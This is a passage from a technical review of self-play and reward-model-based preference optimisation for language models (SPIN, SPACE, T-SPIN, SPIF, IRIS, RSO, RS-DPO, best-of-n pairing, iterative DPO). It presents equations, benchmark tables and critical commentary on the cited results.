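| SPACE, supervised Zephyr | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

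SPIN barely improved the average score when it started from the base model, though scores on single tests moved more. GSM8K, for example, fell from 38.29 to 32.85 in the second round, rose to 40.26 in the third and fell again to 34.87 in the fourth. When SPIN started from the supervised model, as intended, the average rose for three rounds and then fell by one point, ending well above where it started.

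Wang and colleagues attribute the instability to the form of the loss. If the model's sample matches the demonstration word for word, both answers have the same implicit reward under any policy, so the margin is zero and the pair's loss stays at $\log 2$. As more samples come to resemble their demonstrations, less of the loss depends on the policy. Exact matches occur with short factual answers. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts contains a news item about the singer Liam Payne and asks which song he dedicated to his grandfather. After three rounds of SPACE, the model's reply is identical to the demonstration.

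A constant loss on one pair is harmless in itself, since its gradient is zero. The argument also conflates identical answers with identical distributions. If the model had the same distribution as the demonstrators but the two answers in most pairs differed, the logistic loss averaged over all possible pairs would have a single minimum, at the current policy, by the convexity argument above.

Real data contain each pair in only one order, which suggests another explanation. Once the two answers are equally good, their labels are arbitrary, but the policy can still lower the loss by memorising which one was chosen. With one demonstration and one sample per prompt, little in the data counteracts this. The model would then change in ways unrelated to quality, which could look much like the swings on GSM8K.

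As an early remedy, Wang and colleagues recount, Alami and colleagues proposed in 2024 to take the rejected answers from a geometric mixture of earlier models. This distribution is proportional to a product of powers of those models' probabilities, so an answer is common in it only if all the models give it a reasonable probability. A single bad round therefore changes the opponent less. Chen and colleagues' reuse of the previous round's pairs is a cruder form of mixing and may be one reason their scores kept rising, along with their lower learning rate and higher $\beta$ in the last rounds.

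### Scoring each answer separately

SPACE keeps SPIN's pairs and rounds but replaces the loss with one from noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. In SPACE, the demonstrations are the real data and the model's samples are the noise.

Imagine a pile of answers to one prompt, half from the demonstrators and half from $\pi_t$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer $y$ from the pile is a demonstration is

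$$\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{p_{\text{demo}}(y) + \pi_t(y)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)$$

In the earlier three-answer example, this probability is 78% for A, 33% for B and 14% for C. SPACE puts the trainable policy in the place of $p_{\text{demo}}$ and trains the resulting classifier. With $s(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_t(y))$ and one sample per demonstration, the loss is

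$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(s(y_c)\big) + \log\sigma\big(-s(y_r)\big)\right]$$

The classifier's probabilities are correct exactly when $\pi_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{demo}}$, so in theory one round is enough for the model to match the demonstrators, and another round would not change it.

SPIN's loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, while SPACE's includes each score separately. When the two answers are identical, the SPACE loss has its minimum of about 1.39 at $s = 0$ and rises to about 2.25 at $s = 2$. An identical pair therefore discourages the policy from moving $s$ away from 0 under SPACE, but has no effect under SPIN. The SPACE loss also penalises a fall in the demonstration's probability, which SPIN's loss permits as long as the sample's probability falls further.

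On Mistral-7B, SPACE reached 52.43, and three quarters of the gain came from IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Wang and colleagues also adapted IPO and SimPO, two other preference losses that depend only on the difference between the answers, to the same self-play procedure. Both stayed within one point of the starting average in all five rounds. This supports the view that separate scoring helps, but SPACE and SPIN may also have used different values of $\beta$. SPACE's loss has no $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. If the SPIN runs used the original value of 0.1, the SPIN policy had to move about ten times as far in log-probability to separate a pair equally well. A fair test of separate scoring would give both losses the same $\beta$.

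Training takes most of the time in both SPACE and the work of Chen and colleagues. A round of SPACE takes 0.83 hours to sample 50,000 answers on eight H100 GPUs and 3.20 hours to train on them, so five rounds take about 20 hours. On eight older A100 GPUs, Chen and colleagues needed 1.45 hours of sampling per round, with 4.32 hours of training in the first round and 8.64 in each later one.

More samples per demonstration help only temporarily. With three samples, SPACE's first-round average on Mistral-7B rose from 50.18 to 51.25, and with seven it was 51.06. By the third round, all three versions averaged between 51.75 and 51.83, although using seven samples raised the time per round from about 4 hours to more than 18.

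### Adding the first model's answers

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, propose a different repair, T-SPIN. It adds a third answer, $y_0$, which the initial model writes once, before the first round. The loss then ranks the demonstration above the current model's sample, and that sample above $y_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_\theta(y_r)}\right) + \gamma\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_\theta(y_0)}\right)\right]$$

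The experiments set $\beta$ to 1. The weight $\gamma$ is 0 in the first round, when $y_r$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, and 0.1 afterwards. The same sample serves as the rejected answer in one comparison and the preferred answer in the other. If that sample becomes indistinguishable from the demonstration, the second comparison still provides a gradient.

T-SPIN also drops the reference model. SPIN trains the *change* in a model's probabilities since the last round, but the model generates text according to the probabilities themselves. Wang and colleagues found that in the second round of SPIN, the demonstration had the higher implicit reward but the lower probability in nearly half of the pairs. T-SPIN removes this mismatch by comparing probabilities directly, and the memory saved on the reference model roughly offsets the memory needed for the third answer.

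T-SPIN was evaluated on the supervised Zephyr model using ten tests that partly differ from SPACE's, so the averages in the two tables aren't comparable.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| T-SPIN without the third answer | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

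In the last row, which leaves out the third answer, the loss depends only on the difference between the demonstration and the sample, and it is just as constant on identical pairs as SPIN's. The average still didn't decline in the last rounds, although single tests fluctuated. A vanishing difference therefore can't fully explain SPIN's late decline. The third answer does help, adding 1.7 points by the fifth round.

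Because it drops the reference model, T-SPIN lacks the fixed point that Theorem 5.2 gives SPIN. By the argument that gave the DPO target, the first comparison alone is lowest for $\pi \propto (p_{\text{demo}}/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$, without the factor $\pi_t$ in front. If the model already matched the demonstrators, this target would give every possible answer the same probability. The second comparison doesn't correct this, because it favours answers that have become more common since the first model, whether or not demonstrators write them. T-SPIN's good results therefore depend on each round stopping well short of the optimum.

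IFEval, which rose from 2.76 to 31.08, and GSM8K, which rose from 25.85 to 40.67, account for 4.3 of the 4.9 points T-SPIN gained on the ten-test average. IFEval scores also vary the most between repeated runs. SPACE and T-SPIN, which share a first author, both ran SPIN on the same Zephyr model with 50,000 UltraChat prompts. In the fifth round, SPIN scored 11.75 on IFEval in the SPACE experiments and 22.88 in the T-SPIN experiments. That difference shifts a ten-test average by 1.1 points, so a lead of one or two points in a single run is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

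### Limiting the implicit reward

While SPACE and T-SPIN address a difference that becomes too small, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses rewards that become too large. It treats SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, a technique familiar from robotics. This technique trains a reward function to distinguish an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and trains the learner to increase that reward. In SPIN, the implicit reward serves as the reward function, and nothing limits its size.

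Their analysis shows that after $K$ rounds, the two players' distance from equilibrium is at most proportional to $R_{\max}^2/\sqrt{K}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed. Doubling this maximum therefore multiplies the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee by sixteen. The result applies to a linear loss and to the average of the models from all rounds, but in practice developers use only the last model.

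SPIF, the method that Li and colleagues derive from this analysis, replaces the logistic loss with squared distances from two fixed values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIF}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat r(y_c) - \tfrac1c\right)^2 + \left(\hat r(y_r) + \tfrac1c\right)^2\right]$$

A small extra penalty discourages large changes in probability. Once a demonstration's implicit reward reaches $1/c$, raising it further does not lower the loss. The optimum is therefore finite even when each pair occurs in only one order, whereas the DPO loss has no minimum in that case.

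Leaving aside the extra penalty and the need for probabilities to sum to one, the best reward for an answer is

$$\hat r(y) = \frac1c\cdot\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y) - \pi_t(y)}{p_{\text{demo}}(y) + \pi_t(y)}$$

This changes what happens to A′, the good answer in a style that no demonstrator uses. SPIN's target gives it no probability at any $\beta$. SPIF still wrongly labels it as rejected, but the reward for A′ can't fall below $-1/c$, so A′ becomes rarer without disappearing.

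During training, the gradient norm under SPIN's loss started near 10,000 and soon fell to about 0.0001, while under SPIF's loss it stayed between 10 and 100. The drop suggests that SPIN separates its stored pairs very quickly and then learns almost nothing more from them. Within a round, then, the problem seems to be that the gap between the paired responses grows too large, not that it vanishes.

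In their main experiment, Li and colleagues compared the methods on three models over three rounds, with 50,000 UltraChat examples and five random seeds. The figures are average scores on the four tests they report, which cover science questions, general knowledge and common sense.

| Model | Start | SPIN, round 3 | SPACE, round 3 | SPIF, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
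| Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned) | 63.2 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

The order of the three methods is the same on every model, and the repeated seeds make this better evidence than a single run. But the differences are small, and smallest on the largest model. SPIN didn't collapse here. Its average rose in every round on the two smaller models and fell by only 0.1 in the last round on Qwen3-14B. But the table stops at the third round, which is where SPIN peaked in the five-round experiments. The four tests also leave out GSM8K and IFEval, where its scores had fluctuated most.

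### Changing the loss as the model improves

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, argue that no single loss suits the whole of training. They build a family of losses from the Rényi divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions with an adjustable order $\alpha$. With $s$ again the log-ratio of the policy to the previous model, the loss for a prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRIS}} = -\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{demo}}}\left[e^{(\alpha-1)s(y)}\right] + \frac1\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[e^{\alpha s(y)}\right]$$

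Like SPACE, IRIS has one term for the demonstrations and another for the samples, and its loss is lowest when the policy matches the demonstrators' distribution, for every permitted $\alpha$. The order $\alpha$ determines which answers have the most influence. When $\alpha$ is large, the gradient concentrates on the samples whose probability has risen most since the last round, which are the ones the policy makes too probable. A large $\alpha$ also gives more weight to demonstrations that have already become more probable, whereas near $\alpha = 1$ all demonstrations count equally.

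IRIS sets $\alpha$ to 1 plus a multiple of the estimated gap between the implicit rewards of demonstrations and samples, so the order is high while the model is far from the demonstrators and approaches 1 as the model gets closer. In that limit, the second term becomes the logarithm of the policy's total probability. This logarithm is zero if $\pi_t$ can produce every answer, which leaves only the average log-probability of the demonstrations. With unlimited samples, the loss then becomes the supervised fine-tuning loss. The rejected answers matter most early in training, and their influence should fade as the model improves.

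Liao and colleagues tested IRIS on Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. IRIS reached an average of 44.57% over ten tests, improving in each of four rounds, and beat supervised fine-tuning by up to 10.75 points on individual tests such as IFEval. With 26,000 demonstrations, it also outperformed supervised fine-tuning on the full set of 200,000.

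## Sampling several answers and selecting with a reward model

To build score-labelled pairs, a developer has to decide how many answers to sample and at what temperature, which model scores them, and which answer to reject. The developer may also discard pairs whose scores are tied or nearly tied, or whose answers differ greatly in length.

Sampling at temperature $T$ makes the probability of each possible next token proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its original probability. At $T = 1$, samples follow the model's own distribution. Lower temperatures make the answers more alike, which leaves smaller differences for the reward model to detect, and higher temperatures add errors that the model would otherwise seldom make. Many recipes also exclude improbable tokens. Top-k sampling considers only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling considers only the smallest set of tokens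 whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold.

### Statistical rejection sampling

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the best data for estimating the optimal policy $\pi^*$ would be pairs sampled from $\pi^*$ itself. Nobody can sample from that policy before training it. But its formula is known up to a constant, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and an old statistical technique can turn samples from the reference model into approximate samples from $\pi^*$. Their method, RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimisation), draws an answer $y$ from the supervised model and a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, and accepts the answer if

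$$u < \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. The chance of drawing a particular answer and then accepting it is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ times the right-hand side. Since $r_{\max}$ is the same for all the candidates, this product is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, as required. Subtracting $r_{\max}$ keeps the acceptance probability from exceeding 1.

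At $\beta = 0.5$, the value Liu and colleagues used, the rule always accepts the top candidate. It accepts an answer that scores 0.5 lower with probability 37%, one that scores 1 lower with probability 14%, and one that scores 2 lower with probability 2%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the rule accepts only the highest scorer. With a very large $\beta$, it accepts every candidate, which restores the supervised model's distribution. A developer who trusts the reward model more can therefore choose a smaller $\beta$.

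Liu and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, applied the acceptance rule until it had accepted eight, and paired those eight. They used a ranking model that takes two answers as input to choose which answer in each pair to reject. The acceptance rule needs a separate score for each answer, so they used the same model to compare every answer with one baseline answer and took the log-odds of winning as the score.

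Because both answers in a pair have passed the acceptance rule, the rejected one is usually better than an ordinary sample. In the Southampton example, the answer with invented percentages scored 3 points below the best one, so RSO would accept it about once in 400 attempts, whereas best-against-worst selection would use it as the rejected response every time.

For summaries of Reddit posts, Liu and colleagues measured how often a judge model preferred the trained policy's summary to the one in the supervised dataset. It preferred RSO's summaries 71.9% of the time. Randomly pairing eight ordinary samples gave 68.5%, and randomly pairing all 64 gave 68.8%, so eight times as many pairs made almost no difference. A tournament among the 64, in which the winners of each round meet in the next, gave 71.1%. Tournaments and RSO's acceptance rule both produce more pairs of good answers than random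 pairing does.

Human raters preferred RSO's summaries in 48% of cases, those from the policy trained on existing human-labelled pairs in 21%, and those from the policy trained on ordinary samples in 10%. The acceptance rule helped less for dialogue, where it raised the win rate given by the judge from 39.6% to 41.0%.

### Requiring a minimum score gap

RS-DPO, by Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, replaces the acceptance rule with a threshold on the difference between two scores. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 1 from a supervised Llama-2-7B, scored them with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model and considered all 120 pairs. They kept every pair for which

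$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

With $\tau = 1$, the left-hand side is the Bradley–Terry probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$. A threshold of $\eta = 0.85$ then corresponds to a score gap of 1.73.

A prompt can contribute many pairs or none under this rule, so training concentrates on prompts where the model's answers vary most in score. On Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, a threshold of 0.85 kept 32,640 of about 1.2 million possible pairs. The table compares three thresholds on that dataset and on WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers. The win rates come from 300 questions in the original AlpacaEval, which uses a weaker baseline than AlpacaEval 2. Their standard errors are about 2.5 points.

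| Prompts | $\eta$ | Minimum gap | Pairs | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.90 | 2.20 | 12,795 | 73.8 | 5.44 |
| Anthropic | 0.85 | 1.73 | 32,640 | 74.2 | 5.49 |
| Anthropic | 0.80 | 1.39 | 63,938 | 79.7 | 5.36 |
| WebGPT | 0.90 | 2.20 | 12,611 | 71.9 | 5.35 |
| WebGPT | 0.85 | 1.73 | 33,755 | 74.9 | 5.35 |
| WebGPT | 0.80 | 1.39 | 70,510 | 67.6 | 5.20 |

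Lowering the threshold to 0.80 gave the highest win rate on one dataset and the lowest on the other, so these results don't show which gap is best. Pairing only the best and worst answers to each prompt gave 72.5% and 5.34 on the Anthropic prompts, slightly below the results with a threshold of 0.90.

Khaki and colleagues also varied $\tau$, but this too only changes the minimum gap, since the rule depends only on whether the gap exceeds $\tau\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. With $\tau = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.85$, the minimum gap is again 1.39, and the rule kept 63,796 pairs, almost the same number as in the third row. That run scored 77.3%, compared with 79.7% for the run in the third row. Because the settings are nearly identical, the 2.4-point difference indicates how noisy the results in this table are.

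A threshold that suits one reward model may not suit another. Khaki and colleagues trained a second reward model on less data, and its scores were clustered more closely around their mean. With a threshold of 0.85, they kept 11,458 WebGPT pairs using this model, compared with 33,755 using the first.

*Ada-RS* (2026) softens the gap rule by applying RSO's acceptance formula to pairs, using the score gap in place of the score. It always keeps the pair with the widest gap and keeps narrower ones with lower probability. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) tightens the rule by setting a minimum gap and also requiring the chosen answer to be basically correct and the rejected one to have definite flaws. It keeps at most the four widest pairs per instruction and uses each answer at most twice, so that a single very bad answer can't be the rejected response in many pairs.

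### One pair per prompt

For SimPO, Meng and colleagues used a simpler method than RSO or RS-DPO, taking the best and worst of five answers. Their results depended heavily on the scorer. DPO brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 40.3% when PairRM ranked the answers, and 48.2% when ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, ranked them. Win rates at this level have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the eight-point difference is well beyond chance. Even the strongest reward model in *RMGAP* (2026) found the best of four answers only 49% of the time.

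DPO with ArmoRM's pairs raised the model's chat scores but lowered its score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 68.7 to 54.5. The learning rate may have contributed more to this drop than the selection rule. In a separate test of SimPO on the same model, the GSM8K score fell from 78.5 to 77.0 with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and to 57.4 with $10^{-6}$.

Developers still pair the best answer with the worst, but with extra filters. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two Japanese language models that reason before they answer. The developers sampled four answers per prompt from each supervised model, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b graded the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 10.

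They then kept only pairs with a top score above 6 and a gap of at least 2. The score threshold excludes prompts where even the best answer is poor. They also dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. If judges tend to score longer answers higher, the chosen response will usually be the longer one, and the model can learn to write longer answers that are no better. For safety prompts, they used a scale from 1 to 5, with a minimum top score of 4 and a minimum gap of 1. The smaller model ended up with 154,561 pairs and the larger with 144,131.

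Filters like these change the mix of prompts as well as the quality of pairs. On a set of Japanese school mathematics problems, the smaller model supplied 2,251 pairs when it reasoned briefly and only 478 when it reasoned at length, probably because longer reasoning more often gave four correct answers, with no difference in quality for the judge to detect.

Whole-number grades also produce many ties. When several answers tied for the top score, the LLM-jp-4 developers chose one at random, and when several tied for the bottom score, they kept up to two as rejected responses. Discarding ties instead can remove much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared answers on a short list of criteria to build training pairs for a reward model, and discarding ties left 1,220 pairs from 3,600 comparisons.

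| Recipe | Samples per prompt | Temperature | Scorer | Rejected response | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSO | 64, reduced to 8 | 0.7 | Pairwise ranking model | The loser in each pair | Acceptance rule for single answers |
| RS-DPO | 16 | 1.0 | Reward model | The lower scorer in every pair kept | Minimum gap |
| SimPO | 5 | 0.8 | PairRM, later ArmoRM | The lowest scorer | – |
| LLM-jp-4 | 4 | 1.0 | Language model as judge | The lowest scorer | Minimum top score, minimum gap, length ratio |

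### Increasing the number of samples

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether best-against-worst selection improves with every extra sample, as it would if a wider reward gap always made a better pair. They used four models: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and the instruction-tuned versions released by Meta and Mistral. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts at a temperature of 0.8 and scored them with ArmoRM.

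Increasing the number of samples from two to five raised the length-controlled win rate of all four models by between 0.9 and 13.4 points. Using more than five brought no lasting gain. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out which of the two answers was responsible, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 samples per prompt and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They then selected seven answers: the lowest scorer, the highest scorer, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. These seven answers form 21 pairings, and the higher scorer in each was always the chosen response. They trained each of the four models once on every pairing, for a total of 84 runs.

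The best pairing was usually to choose the answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ and reject the one at $\mu-2\sigma$. With it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18%, about 3 points more than with the best and worst of five answers. Pairs of answers similar in quality did much worse. Choosing the answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ and rejecting the one at $\mu+\sigma$ gave 34.63%, and the training loss for the closest pairs hardly fell, which suggests the model could not tell the two answers apart. Still, none of the 21 pairings left any model worse than it had been before DPO.

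Xiao and colleagues repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives the length-controlled win rates.

| Rejected response | Chosen: the highest scorer | Chosen: closest to $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest scorer | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Closest to $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Closest to $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Closest to $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
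| Closest to $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Closest to $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

When the highest-scoring answer is the chosen response, rejecting an average answer works almost as well as rejecting the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ (48.2% against 49.1%), and the small difference could be chance. Results are clearly worse only when the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one or is the very lowest scorer. Xiao and colleagues nonetheless conclude that rejecting the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ is the key to good results.

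The win rate drops surprisingly steeply when the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about nine of the 400 answers score below $\mu-2\sigma$, so the answer at that point is roughly the ninth-lowest. Rejecting it instead of the lowest raised the win rate by seven points, while rejecting the average answer instead of the ninth-lowest lowered the win rate by less than one point.

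The benefit of so many samples is also smaller than the comparison with 42.0% suggests. Meng and colleagues reached 48.2% with the best and worst of five samples, using the same starting model and scorer. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% when they ran that recipe themselves. Eighty times as many samples therefore gained between one and four points, depending on which five-sample result is the baseline.

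### How low the worst of five is

Few developers have the compute to sample hundreds of answers for every prompt. At 200 answers each, 60,000 prompts require 12 million. As a shortcut, Xiao and colleagues suggest rejecting the lowest scorer among five random samples and choosing the highest scorer among all available samples. They describe the worst of five as an effective proxy for the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$.

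The mathematics of order statistics, the values at given ranks in a random sample, provides a check. For $n$ independent scores from a normal distribution, the expected minimum is $\mu - e_n\sigma$, where

$$e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $z$. The largest of $n$ draws is $z$ when one draw equals $z$ and the other $n-1$ fall below it, so the maximum has density $n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}$. The integral is therefore the expected maximum, and by symmetry the expected minimum is equally far below the mean.

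| Samples | 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 27 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.75 | 2.97 |

If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five answers is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so it is a much milder choice than the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ that it is used in place of. It scores below $\mu-2\sigma$ for only 11% of prompts, and a developer would have to reject the worst of 27 to match $\mu-2\sigma$ on average. For any continuous distribution of scores, an average of one sixth of the model's answers score lower than the worst of five, while only 2.3% of a normal distribution lies below $\mu-2\sigma$.

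Xiao and colleagues use a large-$n$ approximation that puts the expected minimum $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations below the mean, which is 1.79 for five samples and 3.26 for 200. The error is largest when $n$ is small, and it makes the worst of five samples look much closer to $\mu-2\sigma$ than it is.

The shortcut still appears to work. As the number of samples for the chosen answer grew from 5 to 200, the win rate rose on all four models, apart from a slight drop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. With a second reward model, Skywork, the win rate rose and then levelled off. Xiao and colleagues show these results only as curves. Their headline figure of 49.1% with 400 samples matches the run in which the rejected answer was the one closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, so it doesn't test the shortcut.

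A milder rejected response does no harm, possibly because the worst of five responses usually falls between $\mu-2\sigma$ and $\mu$, and win rates in the 400-sample table hardly changed across that range.

### A truncated answer among five samples

This invented example shows what can go wrong with the lowest-scoring answers. A model writes five answers under a limit of 512 tokens. Four are complete, each about 320 tokens long, and the reward model scores them 2.1, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.7. The fifth gets stuck repeating a list, reaches the limit mid-sentence and scores −6.0.

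| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | 2.1 chosen, −6.0 rejected |
| Best against the answer closest to $\mu-2\sigma$ | 2.1 chosen, −6.0 rejected |
| RS-DPO with $\eta = 0.85$ | Four pairs, all with −6.0 rejected |
| RSO with $\beta = 0.5$ | Accepts −6.0 about once in 11 million attempts |
| Best against worst, with a maximum length ratio of 1.5 | No pair, since 512 is 1.6 times 320 |
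| Best against worst, after removing unfinished answers | 2.1 chosen, 0.7 rejected |

Requiring a minimum reward gap worsens the problem in this example. The widest gap between two complete answers is 1.4, below the 1.73 that RS-DPO requires, so only pairs with the truncated answer remain. The length filter excludes these pairs but discards the whole prompt. Removing truncated answers before scoring keeps the prompt and yields a pair that differs in quality.

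Rejecting the answer closest to $\mu-2\sigma$ doesn't help with so few samples. The truncated answer lowers the mean to −0.08 and raises the standard deviation to 3.0, so $\mu-2\sigma$ is −6.07, almost exactly that answer's score. The rule does work with 200 samples. Suppose two answers are truncated and score −6.0, and the other 198 scores have a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then $\mu-2\sigma$ is about −0.45, and the closest answer is the worst of the complete ones, with a score near zero.

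The pair with the truncated answer has a correct label, and a few such pairs may discourage the model from rambling. But they become far more common as more answers are sampled per prompt. If 1% of a model's answers are truncated, the worst of five is truncated for 5% of prompts, the worst of 200 for 87% and the worst of 400 for 98%. At that point nearly all the training pairs contrast a good answer with a truncated one, and the model learns little about the difference between good and mediocre answers.

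### The overfitting account

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. When they compared six kinds of pair, pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. In their theoretical argument, the gap between the two extreme scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. They substitute this gap into the term $\log\sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$, which flattens out for large differences, and infer that extreme pairs provide little learning signal and that the model fits the peculiarities of outliers.

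However, this argument refers to the gap between *reward-model* scores, which don't appear in the DPO loss. Every pair starts training with the same weight, whatever its score gap.

The account can still hold if the lowest-scoring answers are often truncated or repetitive. Such answers resemble one another across prompts, so the policy can make all of them less probable within a few training steps. The margin in implicit reward then grows quickly, the weight $w$ falls towards zero, and the pairs stop contributing before the model has learned much about ordinary quality. This would produce the low training loss that Xiao and colleagues observed and explain why the drop between the ninth-lowest answer and the lowest is sudden, whereas the score gap alone would have a gradual effect. Reading a few hundred of the lowest-scoring answers would show whether this explanation is right.

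Xiao and colleagues also tried rejecting the answers closest to $\mu-3\sigma$ and $\mu-4\sigma$. The results, 44.1% and 43.6%, were about as poor as the 43.1% from rejecting the lowest scorer. These results add little, because in a sample of a few hundred answers the lowest scorer will often be the one closest to those positions.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, point to another drawback of large samples. They studied reward models trained on such pairs, not policies trained with DPO. As the number of candidates grows, the learned scores of any two answers move further apart, which makes their order easier to learn. But the comparisons become less varied, until almost every pair contains one of the very best answers and one of the very worst, and the data contain little about the answers in between. This loss of variety can't explain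 the sudden drop either, since the lowest and ninth-lowest of 400 answers are almost equally extreme in rank. It is relevant, though, to whether a sampling budget should go to more answers per prompt or to more prompts.

In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues sampled answers to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs, each selected from 16 candidates, was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs from two candidates each, but the smaller set required twice as many generated answers (32,768 versus 16,384). They recommend sampling many candidates per prompt when labels are scarce, as with human annotators, and few candidates for each of more prompts when an automatic scorer makes labels plentiful.

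## Repeating the process over several rounds

Iterative DPO repeats score-based selection with fresh samples from the updated model, so the rejected answers show its current faults. This can improve a model much more than a single round can, but every round also repeats the scorer's mistakes.

### One round of iterative DPO

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the latest model.
2. Score them with a reward model, a judge model or a program that checks the final answer.
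3. Form pairs, usually from the highest and lowest scorers.
4. Train the policy on the new pairs with the DPO loss, with or without the earlier pairs.
5. Either make the trained policy the new reference model or keep the old one, and return to step 1.

*RLHF Workflow* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and then ran three rounds of training with 20,000 new prompts each. It sampled 8 or 16 answers per prompt (the paper gives both numbers), half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. Each round trained the latest policy for two epochs at $\beta = 0.1$, with the supervised model as the reference throughout. Restarting from the supervised model each round would have meant training on 20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000 pairs, twice as many in total, and the paper reports no loss in performance from continuing instead.

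With batches of 128, a round of this size has about 310 training steps, so the last steps use answers from a model that is about 310 steps old. Fully online training removes this delay by making new pairs at every step. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, introduced by Guo and colleagues in 2024, in which the current model writes two answers to a prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss uses the pair immediately. The model that picks is stronger than the one in training, according to *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024). However, generation, judging and training have to run together, whereas iterative DPO can run them one after another.

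Preference pairs sampled from a more recent version of the model don't always give better results. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that iterative versions of DPO gave much stronger results than training on a fixed dataset. But it also cites a comparison in which training in rounds could outperform fully online training when the reference model was updated more often.

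Online AI feedback also discards how much better the winning answer was. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead have the AI judge score each answer, and use the scores to weight supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. They found that AI scores agreed with people more consistently than AI preferences did, and their method outperformed online AI feedback on MT-Bench and in comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

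### Keeping or renewing the reference model

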